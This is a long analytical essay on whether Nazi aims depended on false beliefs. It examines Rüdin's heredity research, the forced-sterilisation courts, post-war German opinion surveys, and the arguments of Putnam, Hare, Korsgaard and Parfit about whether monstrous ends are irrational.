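The claim that Germany had to seize land or starve is harder to dismiss because part of it was true. Germans had gone hungry during the Allied blockade of the First World War. The historian Timothy Snyder (2010) describes the 1930s and 1940s as a time of environmental panic, in which some European states needed food and others controlled it.

In his later book *Black Earth*, Snyder argues that Hitler denied Germany had an alternative to conquest. Better seeds, fertiliser, pesticides and irrigation would have let Germany grow more food without more land, but Snyder thinks Hitler dismissed them because his whole system depended on scarcity. Snyder quotes him insisting that there was "a limit" to such improvements.

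*The Green and the Brown*, Helen Andrews's review of the book in *First Things*, disputes this. Andrews reread the passages and found that Hitler had described the history of agriculture as continual progress, from the hoe to the steam plough and from manure to artificial fertiliser. He thought only that German farming had limited room for improvement, which she argues was reasonable, since German farms already produced 50 percent more per hectare than the world average and twice as much as those of Germany's eastern neighbours. In 1930 the Party promised subsidies for fertiliser, pest control and soil testing. In power, the regime gave agronomy more research money than any other biological science. *Plant Breeding and Agrarian Research in Kaiser Wilhelm Institutes 1933-1945* also describes a large state programme to raise productivity through science.

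Andrews is more convincing, at least on Hitler's attitude to science, but her evidence does not show that Germany had to choose between conquest and starvation. A country that cannot grow enough food can export manufactured goods and import food, as Germany had done before 1914. A blockade could cut off imports, but that was mainly a danger if Germany went to war again, which Hitler was planning to do. After 1945, West Germany became prosperous by trading, with less land per person than Germany had had in 1937. Nobody in 1933 could have foreseen this, but people could have known that trade was an alternative to conquest.

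### Racial hygiene and Rüdin's unpublished study

Racial hygiene was the German eugenic movement. According to Joseph and Wetzel (2013), its supporters believed that psychiatric disorders, criminality, alcoholism and "feeble-mindedness" were mainly hereditary, and that selective breeding could remove them. *Mentally ill citizens as victims of violation of physical integrity and extermination*, a study of one German city, traces racial hygiene's core ideas to the physicians Alfred Ploetz and Wilhelm Schallmayer around 1890. Ploetz founded the movement's journal in 1904.

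Other countries had similar movements. Indiana passed a compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and by 1928 twenty more American states had followed, according to Read and Masson. In 1932, before Hitler took power, the German government drafted a sterilisation plan inspired partly by American writings.

Supporters argued that medicine and welfare had suspended natural selection, so that the "unfit" were outbreeding everyone else. The number of people in asylums was rising, but this can happen without any increase in illness if families send more relatives there or patients stay longer. Later research also points against the claim about birth rates. In most of the 14 studies that Levine cites in *What Happened After a Nation Methodically Murdered Its Schizophrenics?*, people with schizophrenia or psychosis had fewer than half as many children as the general population.

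Ernst Rüdin, a Swiss-born psychiatrist and Ploetz's brother-in-law, was the leading scientist of psychiatric heredity. He had called for sterilisation early in his career and wanted his research to justify it scientifically. In 1916 he published a study of 701 families of patients with dementia praecox, roughly what doctors now call schizophrenia. If a single recessive gene caused the illness, a child would need a copy from each parent to develop it, and two healthy carriers would see it in a quarter of their children. Rüdin found it in about 5 percent, according to *‘Almost nothing is firmly established’*, a history of genetics in mental health science. He suggested that the illness might require two recessive genes together. Two carriers of both would then have an affected child one time in sixteen, or 6.25 percent, which is close to his figure but does not prove the theory.

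Rüdin's next project concerned manic-depressive illness. *Ernst Rüdin's Unpublished 1922-1925 Study "Inheritance of Manic-Depressive Insanity"* (Kösters, Steinberg and colleagues, 2015) reconstructs it from the manuscript. Rüdin took every patient with the diagnosis whom the Munich clinic had admitted since 1904, whether or not relatives were ill, and had a second doctor check the diagnoses without knowing the family history. That gave him 650 families with 4,351 siblings. Counting the patients who had brought their families into the study would have exaggerated the risk, so he counted only their affected brothers and sisters and corrected for families that had entered through more than one patient.

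He also had to allow for people who might fall ill later. He counted each child under 14 as zero lifetimes at risk, each person between 14 and 68 as half a lifetime, and each older person as one. Families with two healthy parents had 0 × 1,222 + 0.5 × 1,917 + 1 × 118 = 1,076.5 lifetimes at risk and 80 cases, so the risk was 80/1,076.5, or 7.43 percent.

If a single recessive gene caused the illness, the expected rate was 25 percent. If a single dominant gene caused it, the expected rate in families with one affected parent was 50 percent, but Rüdin found 23.82 percent. The illness clearly ran in families, but neither simple model fitted. Rüdin and the statistician Wilhelm Weinberg tried more and more complicated models, with up to 12 interacting gene variants, and settled on one with three genes. They still could not use it to predict whether a particular person would become ill.

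Rüdin never published the nearly finished study. Kösters and colleagues think the likeliest reason is that the figures could not justify the measures he was demanding. They also mention his doubts about the diagnoses and his growing political career, so his motive is an inference. In his official commentary on the sterilisation law, he relied on the 1916 study, presented it as more conclusive than he had earlier, and extended it to other illnesses.

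Well-known psychiatrists had raised the right objections. Kösters and colleagues name Karl Jaspers, Oswald Bumke and Eugen Bleuler among the critics who argued that the mode of inheritance was unproven, that social factors affected the illnesses, or that patients had a right to decide for themselves. But a psychiatrist who doubted Rüdin's genetics could still share many of his aims. Read and Masson quote Bleuler as hoping in 1911 for more eugenic sterilisation and warning in 1924 that the race would deteriorate.

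Günther's typology was pseudo-science because he had no settled definition of race, so there was no clear way to prove him wrong. Rüdin's family study, by contrast, was competent science that he and the regime put to bad use. He tested a prediction carefully and got a result he did not want, then advised the state as though the result had been different. Later researchers have repeatedly confirmed his figures. His careful patient records also helped officials find people to sterilise and, later, to kill.

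### The hereditary health courts

When Wilhelm Frick, the interior minister, introduced the sterilisation law in June 1933, he warned that Germany faced *Volkstod*, the death of the people. The government issued the law on July 14, and it took effect in 1934. Lifton gives the regime's first estimates of how many people the law covered.

| Diagnosis | People the regime expected to sterilise |
|---|---|
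| Congenital feeble-mindedness | 200,000 |
| Schizophrenia | 80,000 |
| Epilepsy | 60,000 |
| Manic-depressive illness | 20,000 |
| Severe physical malformation | 20,000 |
| Hereditary deafness | 16,000 |
| Hereditary alcoholism | 10,000 |
| Hereditary blindness | 4,000 |
| Huntington's chorea | 600 |

The list grouped very different conditions together. Huntington's chorea, a fatal brain disease, is caused by a single dominant gene, but it accounted for only about one in 700 of the people on the list. Nearly half were there for feeble-mindedness, the easiest diagnosis to broaden. Lifton describes an instruction to consider a person's moral and political behaviour when making it. A doctor could therefore diagnose an opponent of the regime more readily than a loyal Party member with the same abilities. In this way, officials could record "asociality", meaning conduct they disliked, as a hereditary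 defect.

Hereditary health courts decided each case. A district judge presided, joined by a public health doctor, who was likely to have close Party ties, and a second doctor who was supposed to know about heredity. People could appeal to a higher court, where some of the regime's leading medical figures sat. Every doctor had to report patients who fell into one of the categories, even if this meant breaking confidentiality. The police could enforce the courts' decisions.

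Estimates of the number sterilised have risen over time. Lifton gave 200,000 to 350,000 in 1986. *Psychiatry and the Holocaust* gives about 360,000, and Kösters and colleagues give 350,000 to 400,000. Thys (2026) gives more than 400,000 in *Was the killing and forced sterilization of psychiatric patients in nazi Germany*. Some eugenicists had wanted to sterilise one to two million people. The law described the operations as protecting future generations. In *Psychiatry under National Socialism*, the German psychiatric association (DGPPN) calls it perverse to offset one person's suffering against another's wellbeing in this way. From 1939 the regime also murdered patients, under the name of "euthanasia".

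### The attempt to eradicate schizophrenia

The policy's effect is clearest for schizophrenia, because the regime reached such a large share of the people with the diagnosis. Torrey and Yolken's *Psychiatric genocide* (2010) estimates that it sterilised or killed between 220,000 and 269,500 of them, or 73 to 100 percent of everyone with schizophrenia living in Germany between 1939 and 1945. The upper estimate is hard to believe, since some people with the illness must have escaped diagnosis. According to Read and Masson, more than 130,000 of the people sterilised had the diagnosis, as did at least half of the roughly 250,000 patients killed. They also report that almost all of the 6,000 or so Jewish patients with schizophrenia were murdered.

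After the war, few people in Germany were living with schizophrenia, as expected, but new cases appeared at a surprisingly high rate. Levine reports figures that Torrey and Yolken took from the psychiatrist Heinz Häfner. Between 1974 and 1980, Mannheim had 48 to 67 new cases a year per 100,000 people, averaging 59. A study in Bavaria in 1974–75 found 48. Eleven studies in other countries averaged 24.

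Psychiatrists applied the label of schizophrenia very differently from place to place, so these figures do not show that Germany had twice as much of it as its neighbours. Ban (2004), in *Neuropsychopharmacology and the genetics of schizophrenia*, notes that in 1925 schizophrenia accounted for 9.4 percent of admissions at the Frankfurt clinic and 43.2 percent at Zurich. *Prevalence and incidence of treated schizophrenia* reports about 46 newly treated cases per 100,000 Germans under 65 each year from 2012 to 2017, and about 41 in 2021. The comparison with neighbouring countries still makes it hard to argue that the policy sharply reduced the illness, and Torrey and Yolken conclude that the policy had no apparent long-term effect on new cases.

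Read and Masson, who reject all genetic explanations of schizophrenia, take this as strong evidence that the illness is not genetic. Levine raises the same doubt. Some arithmetic shows that their inference is too strong.

Suppose that 1 percent of people develop schizophrenia and that a single recessive gene causes it. The gene's frequency, q, is then 0.1, because q² = 0.01. If no affected person has children, the frequency in the next generation is q/(1 + q), or 0.091, and the share of people affected falls to 0.83 percent. This prevents only about one case in six, because healthy carriers, who make up 18 percent of the population, hold most copies of the gene. Rüdin's two-gene theory predicts the same fall in the first generation. His student Franz Kallmann recognised this problem and proposed sterilising apparently healthy relatives too, but carriers, at 18 percent of Germany's population,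 would have numbered about 12 million.

Researchers now think that many genes each add a little to the risk of schizophrenia, together with life experiences. In the standard model, a person becomes ill when the total risk passes a threshold. If 1 percent of people are ill and genes account for 80 percent of the variation in risk, preventing every affected person from having children lowers the next generation's rate from 1 percent to about 0.94 percent. In Mannheim, that would have meant three or four fewer cases a year per 100,000 people, in a city where the annual figure varied by 19. The true effect would have been even smaller, because people with schizophrenia already had few children. The post-war data therefore cannot show whether schizophrenia is heritable. They do count against the idea that a single dominant gene always causes the illness, because new cases would then have almost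 disappeared.

The policy still failed by its own standard, because it did not noticeably prevent future cases. Eugenicists could answer that they were planning for many generations, and that under the recessive theory, sterilising every affected person would eventually cut the rate to a tenth. But that would take about 22 generations, or roughly six centuries, which is too slow for what Frick had called a mortal emergency.

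German experts could have worked this out beforehand. Weinberg, the statistician who helped Rüdin with his models, had published the gene-frequency rule behind the recessive calculation in 1908. In 1917 the British geneticist Reginald Punnett applied similar reasoning to feeble-mindedness and found that sterilising everyone affected would take thousands of years to make it very rare.

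## Whether true beliefs would have dissolved the goals

With better science, the regime could have learned that sterilisation would not do what Frick promised. It is harder to say whether better information would also have changed what committed Nazis wanted. If their goals rested on the false premises about race, conspiracy and land, a Nazi who learned the truth and reasoned well would have stopped being one. Otherwise, he could have accepted that those premises were false and still kept his goals.

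### Putnam's rational Nazi

Putnam took up this question in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), in a passage that Vienneau's *Can A Nazi Be Rational?* (2018) reproduces. He imagined a "perfectly rational Nazi" called Karl. It seems odd to tell Karl that his goals are irrational if he has no other end an opponent could appeal to. Putnam agreed that the goals should first be called monstrous. He proposed to examine Karl's beliefs and arguments instead, and considered two ways Karl might respond to criticism.

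If Karl claims that Nazi goals are morally right, as actual Nazis generally did, he has to defend them, and Putnam thought he would "talk rubbish". Karl would assert falsehoods, such as that a Jewish conspiracy runs the democracies, and he would have no good argument for his claim that "Aryans" have a duty to subjugate other races. Putnam judged Karl's arguments by the standards of ordinary moral discussion, which is fair if Karl is trying to justify himself in ordinary moral terms.

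Or Karl might reject ordinary moral notions altogether. Words like "considerate", "compassionate" and "fair" both describe and evaluate people. Putnam argued that a culture that replaced these notions with those of a monstrous ideology would end up with an inadequate picture of how people behave. Someone who sorted his neighbours only by race, for instance, would have no word for the neighbour everyone goes to when they are in trouble. An individual Nazi might remember what the old words meant, as some scholars understand medieval chivalry, but he would not use them in his own life.

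Either way, pursuing the goals leads Karl into bad arguments or a bad way of seeing people. Putnam thought goals with this effect "have a right to be called 'irrational goals'". But he wrote that being a Nazi is bad because of what it leads you to do, and he did not think the irrationality of Karl's goals is what makes him evil.

### How Karl might escape

Putnam's argument is strong as long as Karl keeps giving reasons for his views. Suppose Karl drops the conspiracy theory and says only that he favours Germans because they are his own people. Ordinary morality allows some partiality. A mother may feed her own child first, but she may not kill the neighbours' child for its food. Karl still needs a justification for going from partiality to murder, and the falsehoods were supposed to provide it.

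He could also offer no justification. If he says only that he wants a Europe without Jews, he has asserted nothing false. His goal may be arbitrary, but that does not make him irrational, because everyone has some goals they cannot justify further. A father can rationally care about his daughter's happiness without being able to say why it matters to him.

Some Germans came close to this position. A 1945 report published by the U.S. Department of State gives the preliminary conclusions of the Allied Psychological Warfare Division, which estimated that "indoctrinated Nazis" made up at most 10 percent of the population. Their stock answer was that anything that benefited Germany was right, so they had nothing to feel guilty about. Facts could still have had some influence on these people, because one could ask whether murdering Jews had done Germany any good. Karl is harder to persuade with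 facts if he wants the murders for their own sake.

Putnam's argument about Karl, the Nazi who rejects ordinary morality, looks circular because it calls Karl's picture of people inadequate "by our present lights", which Karl does not accept. Putnam admitted that "inadequate" expresses a value judgment, but answered that every choice of concepts involves one. He developed the point in *Beyond the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (1982). Physicists accepted Einstein's theory of gravitation and rejected Alfred North Whitehead's fifty years before anyone thought of an experiment to decide between them, partly because Einstein's seemed simpler. Simplicity and coherence are therefore values too, and people disagree about them with no formal method to settle the matter. Anyone who calls kindness subjective for these reasons would have to call scientific justification subjective too. In *The Collapse of the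 Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* (2002), Putnam still defended this position, though he allowed that distinguishing facts from values can be useful for some purposes.

This is a good reply to someone who thinks that all values are subjective because they are values, but a weaker one to Karl, who can keep some values and drop others. He needs coherence and simplicity to design a rocket, but he doesn't need to care about kindness. Putnam held that both kinds of value belong to a single idea of human flourishing, but Karl does not share that idea.

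The claim that Karl would describe people badly is also partly psychological, and one detail from Wannsee counts against it. Heydrich wanted the separate ghetto for decorated Jewish veterans partly to stop appeals on their behalf. He evidently understood that other Germans felt loyalty or pity, and he could predict what they would do about it. Putnam might answer that the notions of loyalty and pity did not guide Heydrich's own life. That is surely right, but then Heydrich lacked concern for the veterans, and correcting his beliefs would not obviously have supplied it.

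### Which came first, the beliefs or the hatred?

A man who gives false reasons for a goal may not hold the goal because of them. One man may have heard the false claim that Jews caused Germany's defeat in the war, believed it, and come to hate them. Another may have already disliked Jews and welcomed the claim because it justified his dislike, though a different claim would have justified it equally well. In the farmer's sum, the first man assigns little or no value, v, to persecution for its own sake, so lowering his credence, p, is enough to stop him. The second man's v is large, and his hatred also keeps his p high.

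The two explanations lead to different predictions.

| | If beliefs produced the hatred | If people chose beliefs to fit their hatred |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching the doctrine to children | It creates hatred even where there was little before | It works mainly where prejudice already exists |
| Refuting one accusation | The hatred weakens | Another accusation takes its place |
| Living for years with accurate information | The hatred fades | The hatred lasts |

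Both could be true of the same country, or of the same person at different ages.

The history of the accusations fits the second explanation better. According to VoxEU's *Hatred transformed*, German towns that had pogroms in 1350, at the time of the Black Death, were still more antisemitic than others in the 1920s and 1930s. Medieval accusers said Jews had poisoned the wells, whereas Nazi writers talked about bankers and Bolsheviks. The accusation changed almost completely, but the hostility remained in the same places. But people in these towns may instead have handed down a vaguer belief that Jews were dangerous, with each generation filling in the details.

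### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Some philosophers have proposed testing values by asking whether they would survive full information. The best-known version comes from the American philosopher Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He imagined a process he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly brings to mind all the relevant available information, as vividly as possible and at the moments when it could affect the desire being tested. Nobody praises, threatens or rewards the person, so only facts and logic can change the desire. Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive this process and irrational if it would fade.

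Brandt thought that desires would fade if they depended on false beliefs, if parents or teachers had instilled them artificially, or if they generalised from untypical cases, as when a child bitten by one dog grows up afraid of all dogs. A German who hated Jews because of what his teacher said, or because one Jewish shopkeeper had cheated him, might well lose his hatred. If his hatred had other roots, he could learn more about Jewish history and still want to persecute Jews.

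Brandt's test uses the information available to the person at the time, including the accepted science. In Germany in 1935, respected professors of psychiatry endorsed racial hygiene, so part of Nazi doctrine might have passed. The test's demand for vividness is also a problem. The philosopher Allan Gibbard pointed out that dwelling on other people's digestion might put someone off dining in company without showing that the wish to do so was a mistake. Vividly imagining a victim's terror would horrify most people but might please a sadist, so the result depends partly on what the person was like at the start.

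Nobody has put a population through Brandt's process. Germany after 1945 came a little closer than most places, because Nazi propaganda stopped and the Allies publicised the regime's crimes.

### German opinion under the occupation

In eleven surveys between November 1945 and December 1946, the American military government (OMGUS) asked Germans in its zone whether National Socialism had been a bad idea or a good idea badly carried out. On average, 47 percent called it a good idea badly carried out, 41 percent called it a bad idea, and 12 percent had no opinion.

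The answers did not move steadily in the direction one would hope for. OMGUS reported the following changes.

| Date | Good idea, badly carried out | Bad idea |
|---|---|---|
| November 1945 | 53% | 41% |
| July 1946 | 42% | 48% |
| August 1947 | 55% | 35% |

The Nuremberg tribunal delivered its verdict on the regime's leaders between the second and third of these dates, so Germans had more information about the crimes by the third. Among people under 30, who had grown up with the regime, 68 percent called it a good idea in August 1947. In June 1949, *German View of Nazi-ism*, in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, reported that the military government had found the number still increasing.

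These people did not necessarily support genocide. They could have counted the murders among the things "badly carried out," and the "good idea" could have been full employment or national unity. Hunger and resentment of the occupation may also have made the past look better. But some people presumably hid their views from the occupying army.

The most useful evidence on antisemitism itself is a survey from the last two weeks of December 1946. OMGUS interviewed 3,006 people in the American Zone and 409 in West Berlin, and sorted them into five groups using eight questions that related directly or indirectly to Jews.

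| Group | Share |
|---|---|
| Little bias | 20% |
| Nationalists | 19% |
| Racists | 22% |
| Antisemites | 21% |
| Intense antisemites | 18% |

More than a year and a half after the war, 61 percent fell into one of the three most biased groups, compared with 45 percent in West Berlin. But the two questions clearly measured different things, since 62 percent of West Berliners in August 1947 called National Socialism a good idea badly carried out, the highest share of any region.

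The interviewers also asked whether research had shown that Germans tortured and murdered millions of helpless Europeans. Among people with little bias, 72 percent agreed, compared with 41 percent of the intense antisemites. Ignorance may have sustained the hatred, since the most biased people had less contact with the news. Only 12 percent of them read magazines, and fewer than half listened to the radio. But hatred may equally have caused the disbelief, since people who hated Jews had a motive for rejecting the reports, and a single survey cannot separate the two explanations.

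The 41 percent, about 7 percent of everyone in the survey (0.41 × 18), are more informative because they accepted that the murders had happened and were still intensely antisemitic. Accurate information about the crimes was not enough to change their attitude. But a person could learn that Germans had murdered millions and still believe in a Jewish conspiracy, and the survey does not show how many of the 7 percent did.

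Education made some difference. Of people with seven years of schooling, 63 percent were in the three most biased groups, against 48 percent of those with twelve years or more. OMGUS did not find that hardship explained the bias. The intense antisemites reported no more serious daily difficulties than the least biased group.

### Pupils of the regime, fifty years later

Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, looked at a much longer period. They used the 1996 and 2006 waves of Germany's general social survey, with about 5,300 respondents in 264 towns and cities, all of whom had German parents and grandparents. The survey included seven questions about Jews, with answers scaled from 1 to 7, where 7 was the most hostile. Voigtländer and Voth defined "committed anti-Semites" as people who scored 6 or 7 on each of three questions, about whether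 Jews have too much influence in the world, share the blame for their own persecution, and exploit their status as victims.

About 4 percent of the respondents met this definition. Among people born in the 1930s, about 10 percent did, roughly three times the share among those born after 1950 and more than double the share among those born in the 1920s or 1940s. The difference remained when Voigtländer and Voth controlled for education, sex and views on the economy. People born in the 1920s had also gone to school under the regime, and their average attitudes were unusually hostile too, but the men were no more likely than usual to be extremists. Voigtländer and Voth think this is because many of the most fanatical young men joined the Waffen-SS, the SS's combat arm, and died in the war.

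They then compared places using the vote shares of several parties that ran for parliament on an antisemitic programme between 1890 and 1912, a rough measure of local prejudice before Nazism existed. Where these parties had won no votes, being born in the 1930s raised the probability of being a committed antisemite by 4.3 percentage points. The increase grew by about 0.4 points for each percentage point of the parties' average vote share, reaching 8.3 points where they had won 10 percent.

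Each explanation of the hatred gets some support from this equation. The 4.3 points suggest that the regime could produce hatred where there had been little sign of it, as one would expect if the doctrine did the work. The larger effect elsewhere suggests that children accepted the doctrine more readily when it agreed with what people around them already felt. (The 4.3 points may be too generous to the first explanation, because the calculation counts a district as having no antisemitic votes if no antisemitic party stood there.)

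Voigtländer and Voth credit schools and youth organisations with most of the effect. They found that the numbers of radio subscribers, cinema seats and Nazi Party members in a town did not predict the effect. However, schooling was the same everywhere, so they could not compare towns with and without it. Children born in the 1930s also lived through bombing, defeat and hunger.

The figures also cannot separate the false beliefs pupils learned from the contempt they learned alongside them. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Taught to hate*, quote a mathematics exercise that gave Germany's 1933 population as 66,060,000 and the number of Jews as 499,682, and asked for the percentage of "aliens" (about 0.76 percent). A pupil could calculate this correctly from accurate census figures and still absorb the idea that his Jewish classmates did not belong in Germany, and correcting his false beliefs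 later would not have undone that.

By 1996 these people had had free access to better information for half a century, yet about one in ten were still committed antisemites. Without a survey of the same people in 1945, nobody can tell how many of the rest had changed their minds and how many had never believed what they heard.

### Certainty as a defence against reflection

Some of them never changed, perhaps because the ideology itself discouraged people from reconsidering it. David Althaus, who studies long-term risks to humanity, gave an early version of this explanation in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*. A long reflection is an imagined period in which humanity would think carefully about its values before making irreversible choices. Many people hope this would correct bad values, but Althaus doubts it would correct fanatical ones, because fanatical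 ideologies forbid criticism and treat doubters as evil. They may also make harm attractive, since a fanatic can believe it is good to make "wrongdoers" suffer.

Althaus and his co-authors later described fanaticism as a combination of dogmatic certainty, hatred of an enemy group and readiness to use any means. All three come in degrees. On their view, a Nazi who hated the enemy group but lacked dogmatic certainty would still be open to changing his mind.

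Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, evidence cannot change a belief held with complete certainty. Suppose a man is 99 percent confident that a Jewish conspiracy exists, and then finds evidence that is a thousand times more likely if it does not. His confidence should fall to 0.99/(0.99 + 0.01 × 1,000), or about 9 percent. If he starts at 100 percent, the 0.01 becomes 0 and his confidence stays at 100 percent. A man this certain has already failed epistemically, so he is not an example of a fully rational Nazi.

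Readers of this account have objected that people commit atrocities without any fanaticism. Genghis Khan's armies killed on an enormous scale, yet the early Mongol Empire tolerated many religions. On this view, the danger comes from one side being much stronger than the other, and ideology is often incidental. Althaus and his co-authors reply that much depends on the values of whoever holds power, and that a plain conqueror would at least be open to bargaining and reflection. The conqueror is a harder case for Putnam than Karl is, because someone who openly wants an empire needs no conspiracy theory, and there may be no important false belief to correct.

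A sociologist objected that dangerous ideas often pass for neutral good sense. She cited the German philosophers Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, who argued in the 1940s that reason could become a tool of domination once people reduced it to calculation and control. Althaus and his co-authors answered that the Nazis had rejected the Enlightenment's respect for evidence from the start and kept only its technology. That fairly describes the men who burned books and told Germans that the Führer was always right, but it fits Hoche and Binding less well. They were professors in a democracy when they wrote about "lives not worth living", and they presented killing patients as a humane and sensible policy. Their values could go unquestioned because they sounded reasonable to other educated people.

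The effect of removing certainty would also be limited. A person can use Bayes' rule to revise a belief about whether something is true, but not to revise a final value, unless that value depends on a moral belief that can itself be true or false. A Nazi who gave up his certainty could lose his belief in the conspiracy. He might then lose his hatred as well, as Brandt's process gives some reason to hope. But he might be what the philosopher R. M. Hare called a fanatic, someone who holds to an ideal even when he imagines himself as its victim. In that case, new facts about Jews would not change his ideal.

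## Whether reason itself condemns monstrous ends

Suppose a Nazi has no false beliefs and knows that the doctrine's claims about race, conspiracy and land are false. His preferences satisfy the axioms of rational choice. He simply wants a Europe without Jews, and he is good at bringing it about. Putnam's complaint about falsehoods and bad arguments does not apply to him, because he offers neither.

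Almost everyone would call this man evil. Several philosophers have tried to show that he is also irrational, but others have answered that he need not be making any mistake in reasoning.

### Hare and the Nazi who turns out to be Jewish

R. M. Hare thought that most Nazis could not hold their views consistently, given what the word "ought" means. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963) he relied on two features of moral judgements. They are prescriptive, so someone who sincerely says a thing ought to happen wants it to happen, strongly enough to override his other wishes. They are also universal. *Richard Hare*, an introductory essay, illustrates this with promises. If you say that it is wrong for me to break a promise to you, but not for you to break the same promise to me in exactly the same situation, you have made a mistake in reasoning.

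Applied to the Nazi, the argument runs as follows.

1. The Nazi judges that people ought to kill Jews because they are Jews.
2. Moral judgements are universal, so he must judge the same about himself if he proves to be Jewish.
3. Moral judgements are prescriptive, so he must want others to kill him in that case.
4. He does not want this.
5. He therefore cannot sincerely judge that people ought to kill Jews.

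The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* describes a milder version of the argument, involving debt. A owes money to B, who owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. If B says that he ought to imprison A, he commits himself to a principle under which C ought to imprison B. Hare thought the argument kept its force even if B owed nothing, because the principle would still apply if he did.

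Hare also described a way to put the question to a real Nazi. Someone shows him convincing evidence that he and his wife were both born to Jewish parents, waits while he considers what should happen to them, and then admits that the evidence was forged. The Nazi now has to say whether he still thinks about Jews as he did before he saw it. The situation was plausible, since the Nazi Party investigated a rumour in 1932 that Heydrich had Jewish ancestry, though it cleared him.

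The weak point of Hare's argument in *Freedom and Reason* is its assumption that the Nazi would not want to die if he were Jewish, which could be false. Hare accepted that a fanatic might sincerely say "then kill me too". Such a man is consistent, and the argument provides no further objection to his position. Hare expected fanatics to be rare. Hitler's exemptions from the racial laws suggest that the regime was not full of them.

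Hare later argued, in *Moral Thinking* (1981), that anyone who makes a moral judgement must imagine himself in the place of everyone it affects and treat the preferences he would have in each place as if they were his own. The fanatic's ideal then counts as just one more preference. Suppose it has a strength of 10, while each of three victims has a preference for staying alive with a strength of 8. Having imagined himself in all four places, the fanatic should prefer that the victims live, by 24 to 10. If he still insists on his ideal, he is giving a preference extra weight because it is his, which Hare regarded as a kind of egoism.

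Hare's theory requires adding up preferences, and the total could favour the Nazis. In 1933 Germany had about 131 non-Jews for every Jew. If each non-Jewish German had wanted the Jews dead with only a hundredth of the strength with which each Jew wanted to live, the sum would have supported killing them. Hare could avoid this by counting only people's preferences about their own experiences, and he sometimes wrote as though only people's interests mattered. But he wanted to derive his theory from the logic of moral words, and it is hard to see how the meaning of "ought" could determine which preferences to leave out.

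It is also doubtful that imagining oneself in someone else's place commits a person to anything. I can imagine being Napoleon at Waterloo and understand how badly he wanted to win without wanting him to win, even in the imagined case where I am him. Hare replied that supposing "I am Napoleon" involves taking on some of Napoleon's wishes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that he could prove this from the meaning of "I". If he could not, a Nazi can vividly imagine being a Jew who wants to live, yet still want that Jew dead.

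The Nazi imagined here only wants Jews dead and has never said that anyone *ought* to kill them. Hare accepted that people can escape the constraints of morality by declining to make moral judgements, so his argument does not apply to someone who never makes one.

### Korsgaard and the value of one's own humanity

To succeed against him, an argument would have to start from something he cannot refuse to do. Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher who follows Kant, starts from the pursuit of ends. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard (2021) restates an argument she first published in 1986, which in outline runs as follows.

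1. A rational agent cannot decide to pursue an end without taking it to be good.
2. Most ends are things that people happen to want, and these are not good in themselves.
3. An agent must therefore suppose that his own rational choice makes his ends good.
4. In doing so, he places a value on his "humanity", which was Kant's name for the capacity to set ends by rational choice.
5. He must therefore value humanity as an end in itself, in other people as well as in himself.

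Readers objected that something can make value possible without being valuable. Nobody could value anything without oxygen, for instance, but we don't have to treat oxygen as an end in itself. Korsgaard now answers this better than she did in 1986. She argues that valuing a person just is treating what matters to them as worth pursuing. Someone who pursues his own interests only because they are his is already valuing himself.

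The other common objection is that the Nazi might value only his own humanity, or only that of Germans. The new answer does not remove this difficulty and may make it worse. If valuing people means treating their interests as worth pursuing, then he plainly values Germans but not Jews, and he would need some further reason to value Jews as well.

In lectures in the 1990s, Korsgaard offered two arguments. The first concerns practical identity, her term for a description under which a person values himself and finds his life worth living. He may think of himself as a father, a soldier or a German, and each identity gives him reasons and obligations. If he asks why being German should matter to him, Korsgaard answers that human beings need some such identity to act at all. If he accepts that this need matters, he is valuing himself as a human being, an identity he shares with the people he wants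 to kill.

This confuses the explanation of a commitment with its object. A father may know that he loves his daughter because human parents tend to love their children, but knowing this does not make him love every child or think that parental love matters wherever it occurs. Similarly, the Nazi can agree that he needs an identity because he is human, yet care only that he and other Germans have one.

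The philosopher G. A. Cohen raised a related objection using the example of a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. If obligations come from practical identity, this man's code seems to oblige him to commit murder. Korsgaard replied that it does in a sense, but that he would find himself obliged to give up the code if he reflected far enough. Her reply depends on the argument about humanity that the Nazi has just resisted.

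Her second reason concerns conversation. Korsgaard agreed with her critics that consistency alone can only make the Nazi admit that a Jew's life matters *to the Jew*, but she argued that reasons, like the meanings of words, cannot belong to one person alone. Suppose you are tormenting a stranger, who asks how you would like it if someone did that to you. You would resent it and think your tormentor was obliged to stop. If that obligation comes from your being a person, then the stranger's objection puts you under the same obligation. Korsgaard thought you could escape this only by hearing the stranger's words as noise, which nobody who knows the language can do.

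But a person can understand a plea without accepting it as a reason. Staff at the killing centres told people they were going to take a shower, and the lie worked because the staff understood what their victims feared and hoped. A card player also uses his understanding of what his opponent wants to beat him. Korsgaard is right that it is hard to ignore someone who speaks to you, and this may have restrained many people, but it does not show that a person who manages to ignore the plea has reasoned badly.

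### Parfit's irrational desires and the coherent Caligula

In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) argued that some desires are irrational in themselves, even if they involve no inconsistency. He was partly answering theories like Brandt's. If someone who knew the facts and was thinking clearly still preferred the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger, such a theory would make it rational for him to act on that preference. A defender might say that nobody who was thinking clearly would have it. Parfit pointed out that this is either a definition of "thinking clearly", which admits that the desire itself is at fault, or a prediction that might turn out false.

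Parfit's best-known example is a man with Future-Tuesday Indifference. The man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, but not at all about those that will come on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday. He knows that the agony will hurt just as much on a Tuesday, that he will be the one who suffers, and that Tuesdays are a convention of the calendar. When Tuesday comes, he will mind the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit concluded that the man's preference is irrational, because he has no reason to prefer agony just because it falls on a Tuesday.

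Another of Parfit's examples comes closer to Nazism. A man with Within-a-Mile Altruism cares greatly about anyone who lives less than a mile from his home, and little about anyone farther away. He gives generously to the victims of a fire nine-tenths of a mile away, but nothing to victims a mile and a quarter away. Parfit thought it reasonable to care more about one's own community, but irrational to base that concern on an arbitrary line on a map.

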